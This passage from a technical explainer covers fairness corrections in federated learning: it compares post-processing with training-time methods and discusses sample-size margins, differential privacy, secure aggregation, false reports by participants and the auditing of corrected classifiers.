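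MFOpt performed poorly in this comparison, lowering accuracy on Compas to 0.63 and leaving a selection gap of 0.26. Jiang and Dobriban attribute this to its cutoffs, which it in effect fixes at each group's median score. An indexing error in the published program may also have contributed. A person's probabilities of moving to each destination bin should sum to 1, but the printed constraint sums over the starting bins instead. Jiang and Dobriban had to rescale some of the solver's tables to make the probabilities sum to 1, and rescaling can break the fairness constraints. The method by Celis and colleagues met the slacks on Compas on average, but its accuracy was 0.50, no better than random guessing.

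The gap between groups on a criterion left out of the program can also grow much larger. In another run on the five racial groups, Jiang and Dobriban enforced equal opportunity, predictive parity and equal reliability of negative predictions, with slacks of 0.10. Accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.57, the selection gap rose from 0.24 to 0.48, and the gap in false positive rates rose from 0.09 to 0.57. A designer who enforces one set of criteria should still measure the others.

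### What carries over to federated data

The method needs few changes. Each community can upload its counts at a fixed set of cutoffs, and the server can choose a point for each group in each community. A local criterion compares two of those points, and a global criterion compares weighted averages of them, so every constraint stays linear. This is the score-band program in a different form. In Step 3, each community can then build its own rule with as few random changes as possible. The slacks keep their meaning, since both approaches limit the largest gap between any two groups.

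Jiang and Dobriban's results are harder to carry over to a federated network. They split one pool of records at random into training, correction and test sets, so the three sets differ only by chance. In a federated network, each community has its own base-rate gap and its own ceiling on J.

Each local constraint is also fitted on fewer records. Jiang and Dobriban fitted the correction on about 580,000 income records, and the gaps on test records varied by about 0.01 from run to run. With about 1,850 Compas records, the gaps varied by about 0.03. If five communities shared those 1,850 records equally, the variation in each would be about √5 times larger, or nearly 0.07, which is more than the slack.

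The pooled results suggest that the loss from enforcing both criteria can be small when every base-rate gap is small. They do not support expecting a small loss in a network where some communities have large gaps.

### Building the constraint into federated training

FairFed, by Ezzeldin and colleagues, recalculates the global fairness gap and each community's local gap in every round, and gives more weight in the average model to communities whose local gap is close to the global one. It covers demographic parity and equal opportunity, and adds only a few numbers to each upload.

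Reweighting alone cannot remove a gap that all the communities share. If every local gap and the global gap are 0.20, the weights don't change. The same happens if two communities have opposite gaps that cancel when the data are pooled. FairFed therefore works best alongside a fairness method inside each community, though that method can cause problems of its own.

*Improving Fairness via Federated Learning* (Zeng, Chen and Lee, 2021) instead presents FedFB, which reweights training examples by adapting FairBatch, a technique for pooled data. An example's weight depends on the person's group and, for some criteria, on the outcome. The server adjusts the weights between rounds according to how the model performs on each group across the network. FedFB can target demographic parity, equalised odds or equal opportunity, but only one global criterion at a time. It exchanges group figures once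 per round, whereas some earlier methods do so at every local training step.

Zeng and colleagues also explain why training fair models separately in each community and then combining them can fail. In one of their examples, two communities have the same mix of groups, but the feature that predicts the outcome varies far more in one than in the other. Each community trains a classifier that meets demographic parity on its own records, and the network averages the two. The global selection gap then stays above about 0.21, however little slack each community allows. A classifier that selects both groups at equal rates in its own community may not do so in the other, and the averaged classifier is used in both. Under similar assumptions, Zeng and colleagues prove that federated averaging with local fairness constraints can reach a smaller gap, though not as small as training on the pooled records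 can.

*Function tracking*, by Rychener and colleagues, adds a penalty for global unfairness to each community's training. The penalty is the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*, which measures how much the two groups' score distributions differ. It equals the average similarity between two scores from group 0, plus the average similarity between two scores from group 1, minus twice the average similarity between a score from group 0 and a score from group 1. With a suitable similarity function, it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

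No community can calculate this alone, because it depends on everybody's scores. Function tracking gets round the problem as follows:

1. The communities report how many members of each group they have, once, so that the server can weight their contributions correctly.
2. At the start of each round, the server gathers a small sample of the current model's scores for each group, and sends both samples out with the model.
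3. Each community compares its own members' scores with the samples. Where group 0's scores are more common than group 1's, the penalty pushes members of group 0 away from those scores and members of group 1 towards them.
4. The server averages the models as usual and gathers new samples for the next round.

The samples go out of date as the communities train, but each new round replaces them. Rychener and colleagues prove that the method needs the same order of communication rounds as ordinary federated averaging.

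In the main tests, the samples had 100 scores per group. One test used a neural network with about 1,600 parameters, so the samples made each download about 12% larger. The increase would be negligible for a network with a million parameters.

Function tracking can also handle equalised odds by comparing scores between groups separately for people with positive and negative outcomes. An implementer could add penalties for both criteria, but Rychener and colleagues tested only demographic parity. A penalty also doesn't set a slack, so the designer has to choose its strength, train the model, measure the gap and try again if the gap is too large.

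| Method | What it changes | Criteria it supports | Extra communication per community |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFed | Weight of each community | Demographic parity, equal opportunity | A few numbers in every round |
| FedFB | Weight of each training example | Demographic parity, equalised odds, equal opportunity | One set of group figures in every round |
| Function tracking | Training objective | Demographic parity, equalised odds and others | Group sizes once, then score samples in every round |
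| Linear program | Outputs of the finished model | Any mix of demographic parity and equalised odds | Eight proportions up and four probabilities down, once |

Rychener and colleagues first compared methods on synthetic data with ten communities, where a person's outcome depends on the sum of ten features. In each community, almost everyone in one group is positive and almost nobody in the other is, and the mostly positive group alternates from one community to the next. A perfect classifier therefore meets global demographic parity but has a gap of nearly 1 in every community. Function tracking removed the global gap and stayed accurate. A penalty on local gaps badly distorted the model, and FairFed, combined with the same penalty, had similar trouble. Local constraints are therefore a poor way to enforce global parity alone in a network like this.

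The differences were smaller on real data. FairFed matched function tracking on crime figures for 1,994 US towns and cities, with each state as a participant. On Compas, divided into three age bands, function tracking stayed competitive with training on pooled records down to a gap of about 0.05. With a stronger penalty, its accuracy fell and its gap grew, which Rychener and colleagues attributed to noise in the score samples.

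### Whether to constrain the training or correct the model

The theoretical case for constraining training comes from Tang and Zhang (2022). In *Attainability and Optimality*, they prove that, for equalised odds, the best classifier trained under the constraint is at least as accurate as the best one a clinic can get by correcting a model's yes-or-no answers.

The proof treats the correction as a restricted form of training. The correction must treat everyone in a group with the same prediction alike, while a classifier trained under the constraint can also use their health data to favour patients who are more likely to be ill. The trained classifier can reach any pair of error rates that the correction can, but the reverse isn't true.

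The result depends on the information the correction uses. Tang and Zhang point out that correcting an ideal score, one equal to the true probability of a positive outcome given all the available information, can also give the best possible classifier. Hardt and colleagues had proved this for equalised odds.

The same is true when a network enforces demographic parity as well, with any mix of global and local slacks. We can replace the best decision rule of any kind with one that gives everyone with the same ideal score, group and community the same chance of a yes, equal to their average chance under the original rule. Because these people are equally likely to be ill, accuracy, selection rates and error rates stay the same in every community. A correction that uses the ideal score, group and community can therefore match the best rule, so constraining the training has no advantage over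 it.

Real scores fall short of that ideal, so the size of the shortfall matters. Cruz and Hardt tested this for equalised odds with a technique they call *unprocessing*. For each model that had been through a fairness method, they reset the group cutoffs to maximise accuracy without any fairness constraint. This showed how good the model's underlying scores were. They then corrected the model with the highest accuracy after this reset, and it matched or beat the rest.

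Earlier comparisons often made correction look worse than it was because they required exact equality from the corrected model while allowing the other methods a small gap. They also sometimes applied the correction to a weaker model.

On three of the five census tasks, however, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computing may explain this, since one of the methods took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. They advise taking the best scores available, whatever training produced them, including training with a fairness method, and then adjusting the cutoffs.

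They tested equalised odds on large tables of pooled data, the smallest with 49,000 records, but not on images or text. They left out Compas because of its measurement errors and leaked outcomes, which is a reason to give less weight to the Compas results of Jiang and Dobriban and of Rychener and colleagues.

The federated evidence is similar but more limited. In tests by Duan and colleagues, the correction was at least as accurate as four training-time methods, and FedFACT's thresholds were more accurate than its training-time version on every yes-or-no task. One likely reason is that the theoretical advantage of constrained training assumes perfect training. Federated training must estimate a global penalty from samples that become outdated during each round, while a linear program finds the exact optimum for the counts it receives.

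The ideal score is also harder to approach in a network. If the same symptoms mean a higher risk in one clinic than in another, a shared model that doesn't take the clinic as an input will give wrong probabilities. Adjusting each clinic's scores to match observed frequencies fixes part of this, but it can't restore information the model didn't use. Very simple models have a similar weakness, because the best one without a fairness constraint may be a poor starting point for a fair one.

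Constraining the training is the better choice in two situations. The first is when the law or the data rule out using group membership at decision time, because a correction that can't use the group loses most of its effectiveness. The second is when the network has access only to a model's final predictions but can train a new model on the original features, which is the case Tang and Zhang's theorem covers.

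Constraining a classifier during training may still leave it needing random decisions. Tang and Zhang prove that a classifier without randomness can meet exact equalised odds only under restrictive conditions on the data. Allowing a small deviation from equalised odds often removes the need for randomness, as in an example from Cruz and Hardt with a slack of 0.05.

For most networks that can use group membership, it makes sense to train the most accurate shared model they can and then correct it. If there is time to train a second model under a fairness constraint, the network should correct that one too and compare the two at the same slacks. Comparing them uncorrected would repeat the mistake that Cruz and Hardt found in earlier work. Correcting the second model needs only one more set of counts from each community.

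## Protecting the counts and auditing the corrected model

A corrected model can exceed its slacks because the counts behind the correction are too small, the noise that protects privacy distorts them, a community reports them falsely, or the population changes.

### Counts that are too small

Suppose a community has 20 ill patients in a group, and the classifier finds 80% of them. The community's estimate of the true positive rate has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 0.09. For the gap between two such groups, the standard error is 0.13. The measured gap would average 0.10 even if the true rates were equal, so nobody could tell whether the community met a local slack of 0.01. Measuring the gap to within 0.01 would take about 12,000 ill patients in each group.

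Reporting only the largest local gap makes chance errors look worse. In a network of 50 communities of this size with no true gaps, the largest measured gap would typically be about 0.3.

The FedFACT thresholds ran into this problem on Compas. With both slacks at zero, Zhang and colleagues measured a largest local gap of 0.064 and a global gap of 0.014. They attribute these gaps to finite samples, which is consistent with the size of the test set. It has about 2,470 defendants, so if the two groups were equal in size, the global gap in selection rates would have a standard error of 0.02, and chance alone could produce a gap of about 0.014. In a community with an uneven mix, one group might have only 100 people, which would raise the standard error to about 0.05. The gaps appeared even though Zhang and colleagues had limited Compas to two communities to keep the samples large enough.

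A simple rule gives the margin of error for a gap:

margin = √(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people used to calculate each group's rate. A selection rate uses all the group's members, a true positive rate uses its positives, and a false positive rate uses its negatives. The margin is two standard errors when the rates are near 0.5. For rates near 0.8 or 0.2, it is a fifth smaller.

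| People behind each group's rate | Margin |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.10 |
| 800 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 |
| 20,000 | 0.01 |

The network can then choose each slack as follows:

1. Calculate the margin from the counts that will go into the linear program.
2. Subtract it from the gap that the network wants to promise, and enter the remainder as the slack.
3. If nothing remains, promise a larger gap, combine several years of records, or drop that local constraint and publish the counts with an explanation.

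The clinic in the linear program's worked example has 250 ill patients in group 0 and 150 in group 1, so its margin for true positive rates is 0.10. With a slack of 0.05 in the program, the clinic can promise a gap of at most about 0.15.

Subtracting the margin can sharply lower the ceiling on J, which depends on the slacks in the program. With a base-rate gap of 0.20, slacks of 0.05 allow a J of up to 0.50. If the margin is 0.04 and the network still promises 0.05, the slacks fall to 0.01 and the ceiling to 0.10. A looser promise that the data can support is usually better than a strict one that makes the classifier nearly useless.

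*Distribution-Free Fair Federated Learning with Small Samples* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a more formal alternative, a post-processing algorithm called FedFaiREE whose fairness guarantees hold for small samples and don't depend on the data's distribution.

### Checking on fresh records

Sampling error affects the result twice, when the server solves the program and when an auditor checks the corrected model. The audit needs records that were not used to train the model or build the program, and every gap needs an uncertainty interval.

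The model passes if the whole interval lies within the slack and fails if the whole interval lies beyond it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. For example, a clinic with 200 ill patients in each group might measure corrected true positive rates of 0.74 and 0.70. The gap is 0.04, but its 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.13, so the clinic can't yet show that it meets a slack of 0.10. With very few patients, the usual formula is unreliable, and the auditor should use an exact binomial method. For instance, if the classifier finds all 20 of 20 ill patients, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width.

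Auditors can get a more precise estimate from the same records by measuring the model's original true positive rate and calculating the corrected one from p and q, which leaves out the random draws. With an original rate of 0.8, p of 0.833 and q of 0, this halves the variance, which is equivalent to doubling the number of ill patients. A separate check of the decision log can confirm that the system applies p and q.

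Audits of large networks also have to allow for the number of checks. Fifty communities with three gaps each make 150 local checks, so about seven would fail at the 95% level by chance. Widening the intervals from two to about 3.6 standard errors on either side keeps the chance of at least one false alarm near 5%.

### What the uploaded counts reveal

A confusion table can expose people even though it contains no names. If a village clinic has one patient from group B and reports one ill member of group B, anyone who knows that patient learns the diagnosis. Repeated uploads can also expose someone, because if a clinic's May table differs from its April table by one person, the difference gives that person's group, outcome and decision.

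*Secure aggregation* lets the server learn a total without seeing the numbers that went into it. In one version, each pair of clinics agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. Each upload looks random, but the secret numbers cancel when the server adds all the uploads together.

The linear program needs a separate table from every community, while the threshold methods need only sums to adjust the global Lagrange multipliers. This is a good reason to prefer the threshold methods when individual tables should be hidden from the server.

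Secure aggregation does not protect the total itself. In a network of two communities, each can subtract its own counts from the total to get the other's.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy protects the total. It requires that adding or removing one person's record change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a parameter. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, since the factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 but only 1.05 when ε is 0.05.

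Duan and colleagues tested this on Adult with demographic parity. Each community added random noise to every proportion before uploading it, drawn from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with scale 1 / (number of records × ε). The typical error is therefore about 1.4/ε people whatever the size of the community, which is 1.4 people when ε is 1 and 28 people when ε is 0.05. An error of 28 is larger than the count itself in a group with 20 ill patients, but it would hardly matter in a group of 5,000.

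| ε | Average local gap | Global gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.019 | 0.015 | 81.3% |
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.017 | 81.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 81.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.072 | 82.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.076 | 0.072 | 81.5% |
| No correction | 0.287 | 0.215 | 84.8% |

Even with the strongest protection, the correction removed about three-quarters of the local gap. The noise made the correction miss its fairness target but did not reduce accuracy, so an accuracy check would not reveal the problem. The difference between no noise and an ε of 1 is too small to mean much, given that the same method without noise left a local gap of 0.039 in the main experiment. The noise would probably affect equalised odds more, because its rates are calculated from fewer people.

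The stated ε also applies to each uploaded number separately. One person's record changes several of these numbers, so the guarantee for the whole upload is weaker by a factor of up to about four. An implementer can avoid this by adding the noise to the eight counts of the confusion table instead. Each person appears in only one count, so noise with a scale of 1/ε gives the full guarantee. The server can then replace negative counts with zero, because calculations on noisy numbers do not weaken the protection.

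### How much fairness privacy costs

Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, work out how far noise pushes a classifier past its parity slack. For a single pool of N records, the overshoot is of the order of

1/√N + 1/(N × ε)

The first term is sampling error and the second is the effect of the noise. The noise outweighs sampling error only when ε is below about 1/√N, which is 0.01 for 10,000 records and 0.1 for 100. Xue and Yu suggest subtracting the overshoot from the slack beforehand, the same remedy as for small counts. An implementer should subtract both terms, because the printed formula lacks a bracket and appears to add the second term back.

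To search for the groups' thresholds, the server needs each group's selection rate at many possible thresholds, and adding separate noise to each rate would ruin the estimates. Instead, each community counts the scores in a set of intervals, then in halves of those intervals, and so on. With 1,024 of the smallest intervals there are ten levels, and each person affects one count per level, so the noise only has to hide each person's effect on ten counts.

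Xue and Yu also divide the classifier's extra errors into four parts: those due to the difficulty of the prediction task, those from learning it privately, those from enforcing fairness, and the additional errors from enforcing fairness privately. The last two parts disappear if the best unconstrained classifier is already within the allowed fairness slack.

When the server combines the threshold counts, it weights a community with N records in proportion to the smaller of N and N² × ε². If ε is 0.05, a community with 1,000 records has a weight of 1,000, but one with 100 records has a weight of only 25. This weighting reduces the overall error, but it would be a poor choice for a group that lives mostly in small communities. The theory doesn't account for this problem because it assumes that all communities draw their records from the same population. It also covers only demographic parity.

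### Combining secure aggregation with noise

If 50 communities each add enough noise to protect their own counts, the total contains about seven times as much noise as it needs. El Bacha, Akram and colleagues avoid this in *Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* by having each community add a small share of the noise. The shares add up to the amount the total needs, and secure aggregation protects the individual uploads.

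Their system, SaFer-FL, uses pooled counts to give more weight in training to rare combinations of group and outcome. On Compas, with gender as the protected attribute and 20 artificial communities, it reduced the gap in equalised odds (here the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates) from 0.076 to 0.018, while accuracy fell from 70.8% to 70.4%. With noise at ε = 1, the gap was 0.043 and accuracy was 68.0%. The noise lowers accuracy because SaFer-FL adds it to the model's parameters, whereas Duan and colleagues added it only to the counts.

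SaFer-FL claims differential privacy for the whole process in its conclusion, but in its written algorithm the communities add noise only to the model updates. The server receives the exact pooled counts, so a network that copied the design would need to add noise to those too. The communities also add noise in each of 300 training rounds, and the paper does not give the total privacy loss.

Every release, including published audit results, reveals a little more, so the total privacy loss matters. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula in which the loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of checks. This gives a lower total than simple addition over a long series of checks, but a higher one over a few. Twelve monthly uploads with an ε of 0.1 add up to 1.2, while the formula gives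 about 1.95 if it allows a one-in-a-million chance that the privacy guarantee fails.

### False reports

A community can change everyone's correction by reporting false counts. In the 800/200 network, the true gap in selection rates is 0.108. Suppose community 2 reports that it selected 320 of its 800 members of group 1, when it selected 256. The reported gap falls to 0.044, which is within a slack of 0.05, so the server makes no correction and the true gap remains. A community might do this to avoid losing accuracy.

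A false report shifts a global rate by the size of the error multiplied by the community's weight in that rate. Here the community overstates its selection rate for group 1 by 0.08 and has 80% of group 1, so the global rate rises by 0.064. A designer can calculate these weights in advance to see which communities could distort the global rates most. Local criteria offer no protection, because each community supplies the data used to check its own criterion.

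In *Fairis*, Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026) study a related attack on training, in which a participant deliberately trains an unfair model but keeps it accurate enough to avoid suspicion. Their defence weights each participant in the average in proportion to η minus its local gap in true positive rates, where η is slightly above 1. If η is 1.01 and three clinics report gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, the weights are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18.

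In a test on credit data from Taiwan, one of the three participants was an attacker whose model lost only half a percentage point of accuracy. The defence reduced the attacker's weight from a third to 0.20. On the Adult dataset, the defence failed against all but the strongest attack. The honest participants had such large fairness gaps that the attacker looked fair by comparison and received slightly more than a third of the weight.

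Trivedi and colleagues assume that every participant reports its gap honestly. They point out that digital signatures prove who sent a figure but not that it is correct.

Ali and colleagues go further by encrypting the counts and requiring each community to attach a mathematical proof that every count lies between zero and its number of records. This catches impossible counts, but a false count within that range, such as the false figure of 320 out of 800, would pass.

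Stronger proofs could show that a community calculated its counts correctly, but not that the underlying records are true, so somebody has to check the records. An auditor who randomly sampled 300 of community 2's 800 decisions for group 1 would detect the false figure about 95% of the time. The server can also compare each report with the previous one and investigate changes that are too large to be due to chance. Secure aggregation prevents this comparison by hiding the individual reports, so a network that uses it depends more on outside auditors.

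### Random decisions in daily use

In the worked example with slacks of 0.05, the lottery changes about 80 of 1,000 decisions. It cancels 64 referrals and adds 16.

Repeat visits can undo the correction if the system makes a new draw each time. In group 0, a patient whom the model would refer keeps the referral with a probability of 0.833. If those who lose their referrals come back once, 97% of the patients whom the model would refer end up with a referral. This raises the selection rate well above the level that the program chose, even though each draw is correct. Tying each draw to the patient's identifier prevents this.

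Staff can also undo the correction. A doctor who sees the system cancel a referral for someone who is clearly ill will probably refer the patient anyway, and should. The clinic should therefore log the model's answer, the corrected answer and what actually happened, and audit the last of these. With 500 positive answers and p at 0.833, the share the system keeps should be between 0.80 and 0.87. A figure outside that range suggests a software error or repeated draws.

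Random referrals have one benefit. If q is above zero, the clinic refers a random sample of the people the model turned down and learns how many people in that sample were ill. In the example the sample is only about 16 patients, all from group 1, so a useful estimate would take several rounds of data.

### Drift and new communities

The program usually loses the least accuracy when it uses all of a slack, so a small change in the population can push the model over the limit. With a J of 0.50 in both groups, a parity gap of 0.05 would grow to 0.07 if the base-rate gap widened by 4 percentage points.

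Monitoring demographic parity gives earlier warning, even in a system that mainly aims for equalised odds, because error rates cannot be calculated until diagnoses or loan repayments are known.

A new community has no correction probabilities, and its arrival changes the global rates. Suppose group 1 has 1,000 members in the network and a selection rate of 0.40, and a newcomer adds 250 members with a selection rate of 0.20. Group 1's global rate falls to 0.36. If group 0 had the higher rate and nearly all of the newcomer's members belong to group 1, the global gap grows by about 0.04. The newcomer should run the shared model on its past records and upload its counts before it starts using the model.

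When a new member joins, the server can recover its counts by subtracting the old total from the new one, even with secure aggregation. El Bacha and colleagues warn about this kind of comparison for model updates. Adding noise to the totals protects against it.

The network should solve the program again when:

- it retrains the shared model, even slightly;
- a community joins or leaves, or its share of a group changes substantially;
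- the whole interval for a gap lies beyond the slack on fresh records;
- the base-rate gap has changed enough that J times the change exceeds the remaining room under the parity slack.

A single figure just above the slack is not a good reason to compute a new solution, because the excess may be due to chance and every new solution adds to the privacy loss.

### The audit list

Auditors should calculate every rate in this list for the pooled network and for each community, using fresh records, and report intervals. The example column shows the worked clinic with slacks of 0.05. The figure for group 0 comes before the slash.

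| What to report for each group | Example | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people behind each rate | 250 / 150 ill | The margin is larger than the slack |
| Selection rate | 0.42 / 0.37 | The interval for the gap lies beyond the parity slack |
| True positive rate | 0.67 / 0.72 | The interval for the gap lies beyond the odds slack |
| False positive rate | 0.17 / 0.22 | The interval for the gap lies beyond the odds slack |
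| Youden's J | 0.50 / 0.50 | It is close to zero, or far below its value before the correction (0.60 / 0.60) |
| Accuracy | 0.75 / 0.76 | It is no better than giving everyone the more common answer (0.50 / 0.70) |
| Decisions changed at random | 42 / 38 of 500 | The log doesn't match p and q |
| Base rate | 0.50 / 0.30 | The gap has widened since the last solution |
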